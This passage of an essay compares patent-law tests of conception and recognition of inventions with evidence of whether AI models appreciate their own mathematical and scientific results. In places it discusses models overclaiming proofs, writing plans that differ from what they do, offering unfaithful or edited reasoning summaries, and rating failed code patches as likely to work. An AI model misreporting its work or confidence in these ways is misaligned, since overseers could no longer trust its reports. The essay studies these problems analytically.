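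They did need a specific and settled solution, clear enough for a person of ordinary skill to carry out without extensive research. The judges reasoned that an inventor with a settled idea may still be waiting to learn whether it works, as most experimental scientists are. But if the inventor keeps changing the idea after repeated failures, it was never settled. The trials of AZT were the normal ones for any new drug, and they didn't change the idea.

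A good reason to expect success can also make an inventor's belief count as an idea rather than a hope. In *Rey-Bellet v. Engelhardt* (1974), Engelhardt had made a compound that closely resembled a known antidepressant, and he expected it to have the same effect. A rival called this a mere hope, since Engelhardt had not tested the compound in people. The judges disagreed because the remaining tests were routine.

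The person with the idea doesn't have to run the tests. In *Applegate v. Scherer* (1964), Scherer wrote to Applegate and asked him to test a chemical against sea lampreys, which are parasitic fish. Applegate ran the tests and then claimed the invention, arguing that there was no invention until they succeeded, so Scherer had given him nothing to copy. The judges rejected this argument. A model that proposes a specific compound for chemists to test is in a similar position to Scherer if it has a definite idea of the compound and its use.

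The judges in the lamprey case did not follow *Smith v. Bousquet* because it did not concern whether one party took the idea from the other, and because they thought its facts were of a different kind. Asher argues that they were wrong about the facts. She wants the courts to drop simultaneous conception altogether because, she argues, the patent statute does not mention it, and it burdens biotechnology and favours companies that can afford laboratories. These are reasons to change who receives a patent, but they don't remove the difference between a definite idea and a guess. The courts have kept the exception. In *Global Health Solutions v. Selner* (2025), the Federal Circuit said it applies when an inventor cannot picture an invention in enough detail to tell it from other materials. The court added that inventors in unpredictable fields do not always have to make an invention before they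 can conceive it.

### The CRISPR dispute

The most prominent recent test of these rules is the dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool derived from a bacterial immune system. In bacteria, two RNA molecules guide a protein called Cas9 to the DNA it cuts. In 2012 a group led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier joined the two RNAs into one and showed that the system could cut DNA in a test tube. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts was also working on CRISPR. Both sides claim to have been the first to invent a version with a single guide RNA that edits DNA in eukaryotic cells, which include those of animals and plants. Lawyers call Doudna and Charpentier's side CVC, after the University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier.

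On 1 March 2012 Martin Jinek, who worked with Doudna, drew the system in his notebook with the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". Experiments in human cells began in July. Doudna called a result of 9 August "very exciting", but her students could not repeat it, and on 11 October she described their latest results as "disappointing". They succeeded at the end of October. Zhang, who had heard about the single guide RNA in June, had already reported successful editing in a paper submitted to *Science* on 5 October, so CVC needed to show that its scientists had conceived the invention before that date.

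A patent office board ruled for Broad in 2022, relying heavily on doubts CVC's scientists had expressed in their e-mails. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set that ruling aside. The judges said the board had confused conception with reduction to practice by requiring the scientists to know that their system would work. The doubts would matter only if they had led the scientists to substantially change their original idea.

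The judges identified three errors in the board's treatment of routine skill:

1. It refused to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have made the system work from CVC's idea.
2. It disregarded evidence that other laboratories had succeeded.
3. It did not consider whether CVC's scientists had described routine methods at the time and later succeeded by using them.

On this account, an inventor needs more than a general hope but doesn't need certainty. The judges sent the question of conception back to the board. They also called the field highly unpredictable and upheld a separate finding that CVC's early patent applications did not show possession of a system that worked in eukaryotic cells.

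Kevin Noonan, who covered the case for the blog Patent Docs, thought the ruling was "almost a mandate" for CVC. But the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026), issued on 26 March, again favored Broad. This time the board weighed the evidence it had previously left out together with the scientists' doubts.

CVC pointed out that five laboratories, including Zhang's, had edited eukaryotic DNA within months of its announcement. The board replied that these laboratories were more capable than an ordinary research scientist. Two groups of specialists who worked with CVC, one on zebrafish and one on worms, had failed at first, and so had CVC itself. At least two of the successful laboratories had also altered the design, using a guide RNA with extra loops at one end, although CVC answered that another had succeeded with CVC's original version.

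The board's evidence about what CVC's scientists were thinking came mostly from their e-mails. On 11 October Jinek suggested exploring alternatives to their "first-generation RNA design". On 24 October, nearly three weeks after Zhang submitted his paper, Doudna wrote that "we know the problem is with the RNA" and proposed trying other versions of Cas9 as well.

CVC had a strong reply. By 28 May its scientists had designed a piece of DNA, called pMJ874, that would make cells produce the guide RNA, and they used it in the experiment that succeeded in October. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board accepted that they might have had the necessary components early on, but found that they were also trying several others and still debating which features the system needed. It concluded that they did not yet have a definite and permanent idea.

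This standard is demanding, because a working component was on paper in May and the later changes may have been unnecessary. It is still useful for models. A chain of thought may list six possible constructions, one of which turns out to work. If the model keeps switching between them, the list shows that it could generate the right option but not that it had settled on it.

The dispute also included a working result that may have existed before anyone recognised it. On 8 August 2012 Florian Raible, a zebrafish specialist working with CVC, ran a test in which about one embryo in thirty developed without eyes, the change that successful editing should have produced. If editing was the cause, CVC's side had a working example two months before Zhang submitted his paper. But according to a slide from the end of August, such mutants "might be unspecific", meaning something else could have caused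 them. Raible stopped the experiments in September. The board described the test as, at best, one unrecognised positive result, and the test did not help CVC.

### Two criticisms of the law

Sherkow, a law professor at the University of Illinois, criticised the Federal Circuit's ruling in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025), before the board issued its new decision. He argues that conception depends on what went on in the inventor's mind, and that other laboratories' results are weak evidence of that. If the inventor is confident and others succeed, their success supports the claim that the inventor had the idea. If the inventor and others in the field all have doubts, there is probably no invention yet. But if the inventor has doubts and others succeed, their success does not show that the inventor recognised the invention. Sherkow cites *Heard v. Burton*, the case of the unrecognised catalyst,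 in support.

This is a good point about recognition, but other people's success can still help to show whether an idea was complete. If ordinary scientists can build a working system from Jinek's notebook, the notebook contained enough instruction, however likely he thought it was to work. Likewise, if chemists can make a drug from a model's description without inventing anything further, the description was complete, but their success does not show that the model could have told the drug from a useless molecule.

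Sherkow also thinks the ruling is inconsistent with an earlier CRISPR case. In 2018, the same court concluded that CVC's scientists had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. He finds it hard to see how they could still have had a definite idea of editing those cells by routine methods. Under *Burroughs*, an inventor can have a settled idea and still doubt that it will work, which partly answers his objection. *Hitzeman* weakens that answer because it requires that the inventor could reasonably have expected success.

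The Federal Circuit tried to avoid the problem by distinguishing the two inventions. It said Hitzeman had claimed the result of a biological process, whereas the CRISPR claims described a system that functions in eukaryotic cells. Sherkow calls this nonsense, because one could describe gene editing equally well as a result of combining Cas9 with a guide RNA or as a function of the combination. He seems right that courts should not use the wording of a claim to decide what its author expected.

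Seymore objects to the two-step theory of invention itself, which he calls a myth. In his view, simultaneous conception is a fiction that lets courts pretend accidental inventions fit the theory. He imagines a DuPont chemist who heats two ingredients to see what happens and gets a crystal harder than diamond. Meanwhile, a 3M chemist works out the same crystal and a way to make it, then makes it by the same method. Under current law, the 3M chemist has invented the crystal in the standard way, but the DuPont chemist does not conceive it until analysis shows what it is.

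Seymore would treat the two chemists alike. He proposes that the inventor should normally be whoever makes the new thing, or describes it well enough for a skilled person to make it. Someone who merely followed another person's detailed instructions would not qualify. The invention would date from the day the thing came into existence, whether or not its maker recognised it.

His proposal would make patent law simpler by dropping the inquiry into what the maker knew. If the rule covered models, a model that printed one valid proof among a thousand invalid ones would count as the inventor of the valid proof as soon as that proof appeared. A mathematician would still have to test whether the model could recognize which proof was valid.

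### A plan before the output or recognition after it

Under both doctrines, the outcome depended on whether the inventor had a definite idea of the invention. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists succeeded without knowing that AZT would help patients, because they knew which compound they meant and what they wanted it to do. Heard knew that his catalyst worked very well, but he failed because he did not know that it contained a different form of alumina, which was the feature that defined the invention.

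An inventor who starts with a definite idea has already specified what to look for, so somebody else can find out later whether it works. If the inventor starts with an unexplained product instead, they form the definite idea only by recognising what the product is. This is why Goff's case in *Invitrogen* depended on what he understood about two mutants that his laboratory had already made.

| | The idea comes first | The thing comes first |
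|---|---|---|
| Example | AZT as a treatment for HIV | The mutant enzymes H7 and H8 |
| What the maker needs | A definite idea of something that does in fact work | Recognition of the feature that defines the invention |
| What the maker can lack | Certainty that it will work | A plan to make it |
| Evidence to seek from a model | A specific plan before the output | Recognition of the feature after the output |

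Evidence of a plan or of later recognition could support a claim that a model appreciated its result, so a researcher who finds no plan should still look for later recognition. A model that expresses doubt about its result may still have had a definite idea. The rule on doubt allows the model to be uncertain whether its result is correct, but it doesn't show that the model had any information about correctness. Someone deciding whether to trust a proof needs evidence of that too.

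A passage in the chain of thought has to be specific to count as a plan in this sense. When OpenAI's model wrote that number fields deserved a closer look, it had chosen only a direction, much as Alpert had in proposing to explore electrolysis. Better evidence would be a passage that described the sequence of number systems and explained why it would produce enough unit distances, leaving only routine details. The passage would also have to come before the finished argument and be the model's own work. If the user supplied the construction in the prompt, the plan is evidence of what the user had in mind.

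A stated plan may also have had no influence on the output. A model can describe one method and use another, or write a plan afterwards that fits what it has written. Comparing the plan with the output will reveal some of these cases. For others, researchers can alter the model's activations to test whether an earlier intention affects how it treats its own words.

Mathematics complicates the comparison because a sufficiently detailed description of a proof is already a proof, whereas writing down a drug's structure is clearly separate from making the compound. A model may finish planning a proof only when it writes the last line, and may have no complete idea of the proof until then. For such work, it may often be more practical to test whether the model recognizes afterwards what it has produced.

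The answer also depends on what counts as the maker. Developers can run a model a thousand times on the same problem and get a different approach each time. Within one run, the model may choose a construction and carry it through, which looks like a definite idea. Together, the thousand runs resemble Goff's laboratory with its hundred mutants, where the right ones were present but nobody knew which they were. A plan in the successful run is evidence about that run, but finding that run among the others is a separate task.

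### How lawyers treat the output of AI systems

American law does not allow a model to be an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which concerned a machine called DABUS, the Federal Circuit held that inventors must be natural persons because the patent statute uses the word "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court made no finding about whether the machine had recognised anything.

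The ruling left open whether a person could be the inventor of something that an AI system had produced. *Bridging the AI Inventorship Gap*, a 2023 student note in the *Fordham Law Review*, discusses two doctrines that scholars had proposed as an answer. One is simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The other would treat the first person to recognise and appreciate an invention as its inventor. The note argues that neither readily fits AI-generated inventions. It recommends that Congress adapt the copyright rule on works made for hire, under which an employer can count as the author of an employee's work, so that the person using the AI system would be the legal inventor.

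A rule based on the user's recognition would differ from the older cases, in which Silvestri and Goff claimed to have recognised things that their own teams had made. A user who spots a valuable molecule in a model's output may have contributed little to making it, and is closer to someone who finds a rare plant on a walk. The law already requires the inventor of a new plant variety to have helped create it, as well as to have appreciated that it was unique and reproduced it asexually.

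The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, repeated that requirement for plants developed with AI. It replaced guidance from February 2024, which had applied a test designed for joint inventors. Under that test, each person must, among other things, have made a contribution that was significant relative to the whole invention. The USPTO now says that the test applies only between people, so when one person works with an AI system, the only issue is whether that person conceived the invention.

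The USPTO classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" but still considers them tools of the person who conceived the invention. That person must have had a specific and settled solution in mind, as in *Burroughs*. Examiners must reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor.

Some patent lawyers object that this approach merges the questions of who conceived an invention and whom an applicant may legally name. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a new antibiotic and the model supplies the structure. The researcher may not be an inventor, because posing a problem is not the same as conceiving its solution. Adding the missing name can usually save a patent that omits an inventor. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), however, the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid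 because nobody could locate the missing inventor. Since an applicant can never legally add a model, these critics fear that many patents on AI-generated drugs will prove invalid. They want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor.

The objection identifies a real risk for patent owners, but it does not establish that the model conceived the antibiotic. It depends on treating the model's contribution like a human colleague's. When a chemist proposes a structure, we can usually assume the chemist has some idea of why it might work. A program that generates millions of structures may have no such idea about any of them, which would make it more like the furnace in Seymore's example. Perhaps nobody had conceived the antibiotic when the model printed its structure, and the researchers conceived it later, when they selected the compound and found out what it did.

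Deciding between these possibilities would require evidence about the particular model and output. The patent office does not need to collect that evidence, because an examiner would have to reject an application naming a model as inventor even if the model had designed the antibiotic in detail, predicted how it would act and chosen it over a thousand alternatives for sound reasons.

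## Records of discoveries made by AI systems

The natural place to look for such evidence is the record of each discovery. Patent courts had notebooks, letters and old samples. For an AI system, the equivalents are the question somebody asked, the text the system wrote before anyone told it the outcome, and the order in which programs and people checked the result.

### DABUS and its novelty detector

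Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built DABUS, the machine in *Thaler v. Vidal*. In 2018 he began applying for patents that named DABUS as the inventor of a food container with a fractal wall and a light that flickers in a pattern meant to attract attention. He told patent offices that DABUS had identified the novelty of its own idea before any person did.

Thaler described a machine with two main parts. The first is a large neural network, made of many smaller ones, which he trained on general information from several fields. Random disturbances to its connections make it produce combinations that were not in its training data. The second is a "critic" network, which monitors these combinations and picks out those that are new enough compared with what the machine already stores. The critic's response raises or lowers the disturbances so the machine develops the ideas with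 the most novelty, utility or value.

If this is accurate, DABUS did part of what the courts required. A maker had to see that the thing differed from what he already had, and DABUS's critic makes that comparison. But the maker also had to recognise the feature that defined the invention. In Thaler's container, that feature was the bumps and hollows that let several containers lock together. The critic could have responded to the shape just because it was unfamiliar, without any information about what the shape was good for.

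Novelty is easy to produce, since even a container with a hole in the bottom might differ from everything in the machine's memory. The critic's other job, favouring useful ideas, therefore matters more. If Thaler could show that the critic responded strongly to the interlocking container and weakly to equally strange but useless ones, he would have reasonable evidence that it had picked up the relevant feature.

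The account comes from Thaler, who built the machine and wanted the patents. To corroborate it, a court would ask for a dated log of the critic's responses from before anyone singled out the container, including the ideas the critic rejected. It would also ask who first described the container in words, because a person who interprets a pattern of active networks as an interlocking food container may be the one who recognises the idea.

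### Search systems with a separate scorer

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combines a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three of the points on a line. Researchers wrote a program that builds such a set one point at a time, and the language model repeatedly rewrote the part that decides which point to add next. The scoring program ran each version, rejected any set that broke the rule, and counted the points in the rest. The best versions went into later prompts for the model to improve. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest set known before.

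The information about this result was split between the scoring program, the language model and the researchers. The scoring program confirmed that the set was valid and had 512 points. The language model's prompts showed which earlier versions had done better, but it wrote the winning version before that version was scored. The researchers knew that the old record was 496 and why mathematicians cared. They could have added the record to the scoring program and had it print a message when a set was larger, but the program would still have had no information about the problem beyond two numbers.

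FunSearch also produced something useful that only people noticed. On a related problem, its researchers read one of the winning programs and saw that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They told FunSearch to search only for sets with that symmetry, which led to a better result. The first program had used the symmetry, but nothing in the system had identified it as worth pursuing. This is similar to Llewellyn Heard's position with his catalyst.

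Google DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve also uses language models to improve programs against a score. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that four mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and that it improved on the published results for some of them. People still had to turn each question into something a program could score, and then turn the output into usable mathematics. Such a system can also discard a valuable idea, because the scorer will rank a program that contains a new method below a conventional one that gives a slightly larger set.

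### How the unit distance proof came to light

The record is fuller for the proof that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's paper *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* presents the proof and includes the prompt and the model's final answer word for word. In the OpenAI podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, three of the company's researchers describe what happened after the model gave its answer.

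| Stage | What happened | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An AI system writes a statement of the problem | The model did not choose the question |
| Reasoning | The model tries many ideas and develops one using number fields | What it found promising, if the published summary is faithful |
| Final answer | The model writes a proof that the conjecture is false | What it presented itself as having proved |
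| AI grading | A grading system reports high confidence | Another automated judgement that the proof is correct |
| Staff review | OpenAI's mathematicians doubt the proof, then fail to find a mistake | When people began to believe it |
| Outside review | Number theorists confirm the proof | The proof is correct |

The prompt defined success as a proof either that Erdős's upper bound holds or that no choice of constants makes it hold. It ruled out partial progress, such as an improvement on the best known bound. A reader could infer from this that the problem was open. The model could also browse the web, and one of the researchers recalled that it began by looking up the word "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. It could therefore have found out that a solution would be new and important without judging its own proof.

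The model began its final answer by writing that it would use "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", a known method for building infinite towers of number systems. It concluded that no constants can satisfy the proposed bound, which is the negative answer the prompt had described. This is good evidence that the model identified the defining feature of its result. It did not comment on the proof's novelty or importance, or on its own confidence in the proof. It did at least not claim that the towers were new, since they were already in the literature.

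Two remarks in the answer suggest that the model had information about which steps mattered. After quoting an estimate from the literature, it adds in brackets that a weaker one would do. It also writes that it builds its towers on the prime 3 to avoid complications that arise with 2. Alon and colleagues found a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that disappear when 3 replaces 2. The chain of thought and the answer therefore give the same reason for the choice, which makes it more likely that the reason was real. The choice was not especially good, as the mathematicians thought that towers built on 2 were somewhat simpler to write down.

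According to OpenAI's paper, which people edited afterwards, the new point sets also disprove a stronger 1997 conjecture about how many equidistant neighbours every point in a set can have. The model's final answer does not mention this further consequence of its proof. However, the prompt had not asked for other consequences, so the omission is weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

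### Why a rewritten chain of thought is a weak record

The chain of thought should be the best place to look for an earlier judgement, but the public has only the rewritten summary, which OpenAI calls abridged. The outside experts also saw only an edited version, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

This weakens the evidence from the passage where the model writes that number fields are a possible source of counterexamples and "deserve a closer look". Whoever shortened the text already knew that number fields had worked. If the model wrote something similar about twenty other ideas and the summary omits most of them, the passage shows much less judgement than it appears to. Rewriting can also change how confident a sentence sounds. If the summary contains no careful check of the finished proof, a reader cannot tell whether the model skipped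 the check or an editor cut it.

The Bristol-Myers employee wrote "2nd crystalline form" in his notebook months before anyone filed a patent application on that form of ampicillin. A summary prepared after the outcome is more like a witness's later description of such a notebook. It is still some evidence, particularly where it agrees with the final answer, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the model's reasoning look purposeful. Publishing the complete original text, including failed approaches, would remove most doubts about the summary.

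### What the nine mathematicians concluded

Arul Shankar, a number theorist, comes closest to describing recognition. He noted in the paper by Alon and colleagues that most of the model's thoughts were about constructing a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went through ideas quickly until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar thought this showed some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try unlikely approaches, and a predisposition to attempt constructions.

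A change in behaviour like this is evidence that the model treated the right idea differently from the wrong ones. Astro-Valcour's decision to buy a licence for its foam was similar evidence. The inference would be stronger if the full text showed that the model abandoned other ideas after a brief look, and weaker if it showed that the model also spent many methodical pages on approaches that failed.

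Will Sawin's contribution makes it harder to explain the change as just the next step in a series of improving results. The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin showed that this gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, whichever system one picks, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of ever larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying number systems, but he kept their size bounded. He had thought of letting it grow but found the prospect "very scary", because such calculations are difficult and often fail.

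Other contributors explained the success without attributing much insight to the model. Thomas Bloom emphasised its patience and its familiarity with a vast amount of technical machinery. Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He said he did not know whether this had happened. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that this one would need fairly few. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him when he thought about the problem.

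These views are mainly about how the model found the proof, which is a separate question from whether it recognized that the proof was correct. A mathematician with excellent intuition can miss a gap in an argument, and one who finds a proof by luck can check that it is right. Melanie Matchett Wood came closer to the question of recognition when she pointed out that the result does not show all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for models to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one.

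### Could the model tell that its proof was right?

An opinion piece called *A Discovery by Accident?* argues that the model could not appreciate what it had produced. On this view, the model produces true and false arguments by the same process of recombining what it learned in training, and only the mathematicians could tell whether this one was true. A coherent chain of thought doesn't show that the model could tell, because it can write an equally coherent defence of something false. The piece also objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failed attempts there were besides the successful one.

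The argument is right that producing a correct proof and recognising one are different abilities, but its claim that the model lacked the second is too strong. It also leaves out the checks made before any person examined the proof. One of OpenAI's researchers said they first asked the model to check the solution, and it seemed plausible. The grading system was also highly confident. If the model that wrote the proof could reliably tell good proofs from bad ones when asked, it would have had at least some ability to recognise a correct proof.

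These checks do not establish that ability either. A grader that approved everything would have approved this proof, so we need to know how often this grader passes proofs with serious mistakes. OpenAI gave no such figure for this problem. The grading system may also have used a different model. In *Bosies v. Benedict*, another person's interpretation of a notebook could not show what the inventor had in mind, and a second model's verdict likewise cannot show what the first model appreciated.

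More is known about the number of failures than the piece suggests. Understanding AI notes that the model solved the problem about half the time when given the most computation OpenAI tried. Two of the podcast's speakers also said they had both seen correct solutions while testing different internal models. So, at least at that level of computation, the proof was not one lucky result among many thousands of attempts. But a model that succeeds half the time could still be unable to tell which of its proofs are correct.

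One researcher recalled that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at OpenAI, first said the proof was definitely wrong, probably after looking at it for five or ten minutes. He later put the chance that it was right at 50%. He and his colleague Mark Sellke had reason to be sceptical, since this was a major open problem, and they became convinced only after a day of failing to find an error. A model trained on the same mathematical literature may have a similar bias against short proofs of famous conjectures, which would make it less likely to recognise a correct one.

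People can also easily misjudge novelty, as an earlier episode shows. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing solutions in the literature, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers, and he called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation". Weil made the claim of novelty, so the episode provides little evidence of whether GPT-5 had treated the solutions as new.

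### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had helped him disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, one can reverse the map near any point. Keller conjectured that a single polynomial map would then reverse it everywhere.

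The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

- z(1 + xy)³ + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But three different inputs, (1, −1.5, 6.5), (−1, 1.5, 6.5) and (0, 0, −0.25), all give the output (−0.25, 0, 0), so no map can reverse this one everywhere.

The unit distance proof is a long argument that one wrong step could invalidate, whereas anyone who knows calculus can check the Jacobian example with a short calculation. If Fable computed the determinant and the three values during its session, it had conclusive evidence that the map worked. To recognize what it had found, it would then only have had to connect this evidence with the conjecture, which it could presumably state.

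Accounts of the discovery agree that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, asked the question. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Alpöge's post, in which he thanked his friend Akhil "for asking about it" and described Fable as another friend, which had worked during the World Cup final. Several people then checked the map independently. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke the next morning to find that someone had already verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in Isabelle, another such system.

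It is less clear whether Fable or Alpöge first recognized the map as a counterexample. Ramos and colleagues say that the announcement credits Fable with work leading to the map. That would be true if Fable declared that it had disproved the conjecture, but also if Alpöge noticed the importance of one formula among many. A transcript of the session could settle this by showing whether Fable identified the map as a counterexample before Alpöge commented on it.

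The difficulty of finding the map suggests that the search had some direction, though it does not show what Fable had in mind. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that a typical map of this size would have to satisfy 1,299 equations for its determinant to be constant, many more than the number of adjustable coefficients. He therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

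Mathematicians later explained why the map sends three points to one. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic. Tao shows that a carefully chosen slice of this construction is the counterexample in different coordinates.

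If Fable had written down this construction before producing the formula, it would have had a definite plan in the sense used in the conception cases. But mathematicians worked out the explanation after they had the map, so their work alone doesn't justify crediting Fable with it. Tornqvist's late reading of the X-ray photographs in *Langer v. Kaufman* failed for the same reason. Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

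### What a session registers and what a model retains

A few days after the announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most people had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and the problem remained open. Cook reported the exchange in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* and commented that of course Claude did not know it had solved the conjecture. In his view, Claude had not even solved it, because Claude was an inanimate tool in a mathematician's hand, like a piece of chalk.

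The reply shows that the version Cook used had no information about the discovery. This is expected, because using a model does not normally change the parameters set in training. During a session the model can draw on everything in the conversation so far, including its own reasoning, but a new session starts without that text. The model will have no information about the discovery in a later session unless someone adds it to the training data or the model finds it by searching the web.

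Cook's exchange therefore does not show whether the session that produced the map recognized what it was. The legal test is what the maker understood at the time, so an inventor who later forgot everything would still have appreciated the invention if a notebook proved it. The comparison is imperfect because a person who forgets usually keeps some traces, whereas Cook's session never had access to Alpöge's. But in both cases it would be a mistake to treat later ignorance as proof of earlier ignorance.

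Claude also correctly told Cook that a counterexample "would actually be a major result in algebraic geometry if true". So the model had the information that such a result would matter, but not that anyone had obtained one. Cook did not show Claude the formula. If he had, without saying where it came from, Claude could have tried to verify it, and its answer would have been better evidence of whether it could recognise the result.

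The comparison with chalk is also hasty, because chalk does not supply a formula that its user lacks, and according to Tao this one was very hard to find. Cook has a stronger point if he means that producing the formula does not prove that Claude understood it. That is a reason to examine the original session, since neither his question nor Claude's answer can substitute for it.

### A result that Claude set out to check

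Anthropic has described a different case in which Claude did much more to assess its own work. Claude found a new result in number theory with the help of 60 subagents, additional model sessions that each take on part of a task. It then had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and download 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work.

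These actions cover more of the four objects of appreciation than anything in the unit distance record. Proving the result again tested its correctness, and searching the literature tested its novelty. The offer to write a paper suggests that Claude treated the result as worth publishing. Unlike a statement that a proof is historic, the checks could have shown that the result was wrong or already known. Claude set them up before Anthropic's mathematicians had given a verdict.

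However, a system might run the same checks on every result it produces, including worthless ones. To show that Claude recognised this result in particular, Anthropic would need to compare Claude's behaviour here with its behaviour after failed attempts. Claude's response when a subagent reported an error would be especially informative. If Claude withdrew or repaired the claim, its belief depended on the evidence, as the fourth part of the courts' test requires.

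The division of labour also makes it harder to identify the maker. Anthropic says that two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried and failed to find new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the first draft. The two that developed the main ideas may have had no information about the results of the checks. The session coordinating the subagents probably had the most complete information, much as a laboratory head may understand a result better than the technician who obtained it.

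A person also influenced the work by sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and Anthropic says that a similarly encouraging prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Such encouragement can make a model more willing to claim success without giving it evidence that a particular proof is correct, so it would be useful to know whether the messages also led to more false claims.

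Anthropic adds that Claude was surprised by its finding and sceptical at first. Surprise suggests that the model compared the result with what it expected. But this is the company's description of its own product, and a model can write that it is surprised whenever the surrounding text makes that natural. The literature search is better evidence because it is an action others can inspect.

### Results that nobody noticed

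Nearly all the published records begin with a success. If a system wrote a correct and important proof and then discarded it as a failure, someone would have to reread the discarded text to find out. Standard Oil discovered what was in Heard's catalyst only because a rival's patent application gave it a reason to unlock the cage. AI companies rarely have such a reason, and they could be holding many unread outputs. People noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's program because the program had scored well enough for them to read it.

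A model may also be able to make a discovery that no one has yet prompted it to make. According to Understanding AI, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found soon after OpenAI's announcement that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture if he gave it a small hint. GPT-5.5 had not yet produced the proof, so it had not overlooked a result of its own. The judgement about which direction was promising may also have come from the hint. Gowers's list of hints shows how much a few words can contribute when most experts are looking in the wrong place.

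Developers could easily keep much better records by saving the complete chain of thought with the time of each step, and by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct before any grader or person responds. They would need to do this for every attempt, including the failures. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and half of them succeed. If it expresses 95% confidence in all 100, its confidence in the famous one is no evidence that it recognized the proof as correct. If it is confident in 45 of the 50 correct proofs and only five of the 50 incorrect ones, it can usually tell them apart. Counting these cases requires problems with checkable answers, so researchers mostly study this ability on questions far less remarkable than Erdős's.

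## How models judge and act on their own outputs

On problems with checkable answers, researchers can ask a model about hundreds of its results, including the failures, and see what it does next. Most studies of this kind concern correctness, the easiest of the four objects of appreciation to check. Most also tested models older than those that disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures.

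### Recognising a feature

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model wrote a patch, a set of changes to existing code, and a fresh copy of the same model read the patch and estimated the chance that it worked. One task was to make an online library's search return an extra identifier for each book. The reviewing copy wrote that the patch added the identifier to the fields the program fetches and "should expose the identifier". It put the chance of success at 85%.

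When the researchers instead told the reviewer to look for bugs, it noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and it gave the patch a 25% chance of working. The patch had in fact failed. The other reviewer could read the same code but did not recognise what the patch did. The instruction to find bugs did not mention the identifier or the later function, so the model worked that out itself. A model that misdescribes a feature of its result once may still be able to recognise that feature when asked differently.

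A model can also describe a result well but misjudge whether it works. In another task, about a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success before seeing any patch. It said the main risk was not knowing the exact term that the underlying software used for the setting. A reviewer then read the finished patch, listed what it added, commented that the "logic seems sound" and raised the estimate to 82%, but this patch also failed.

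### Confidence and correctness

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that they knew an answer, and found that the models could predict which questions they would get right.

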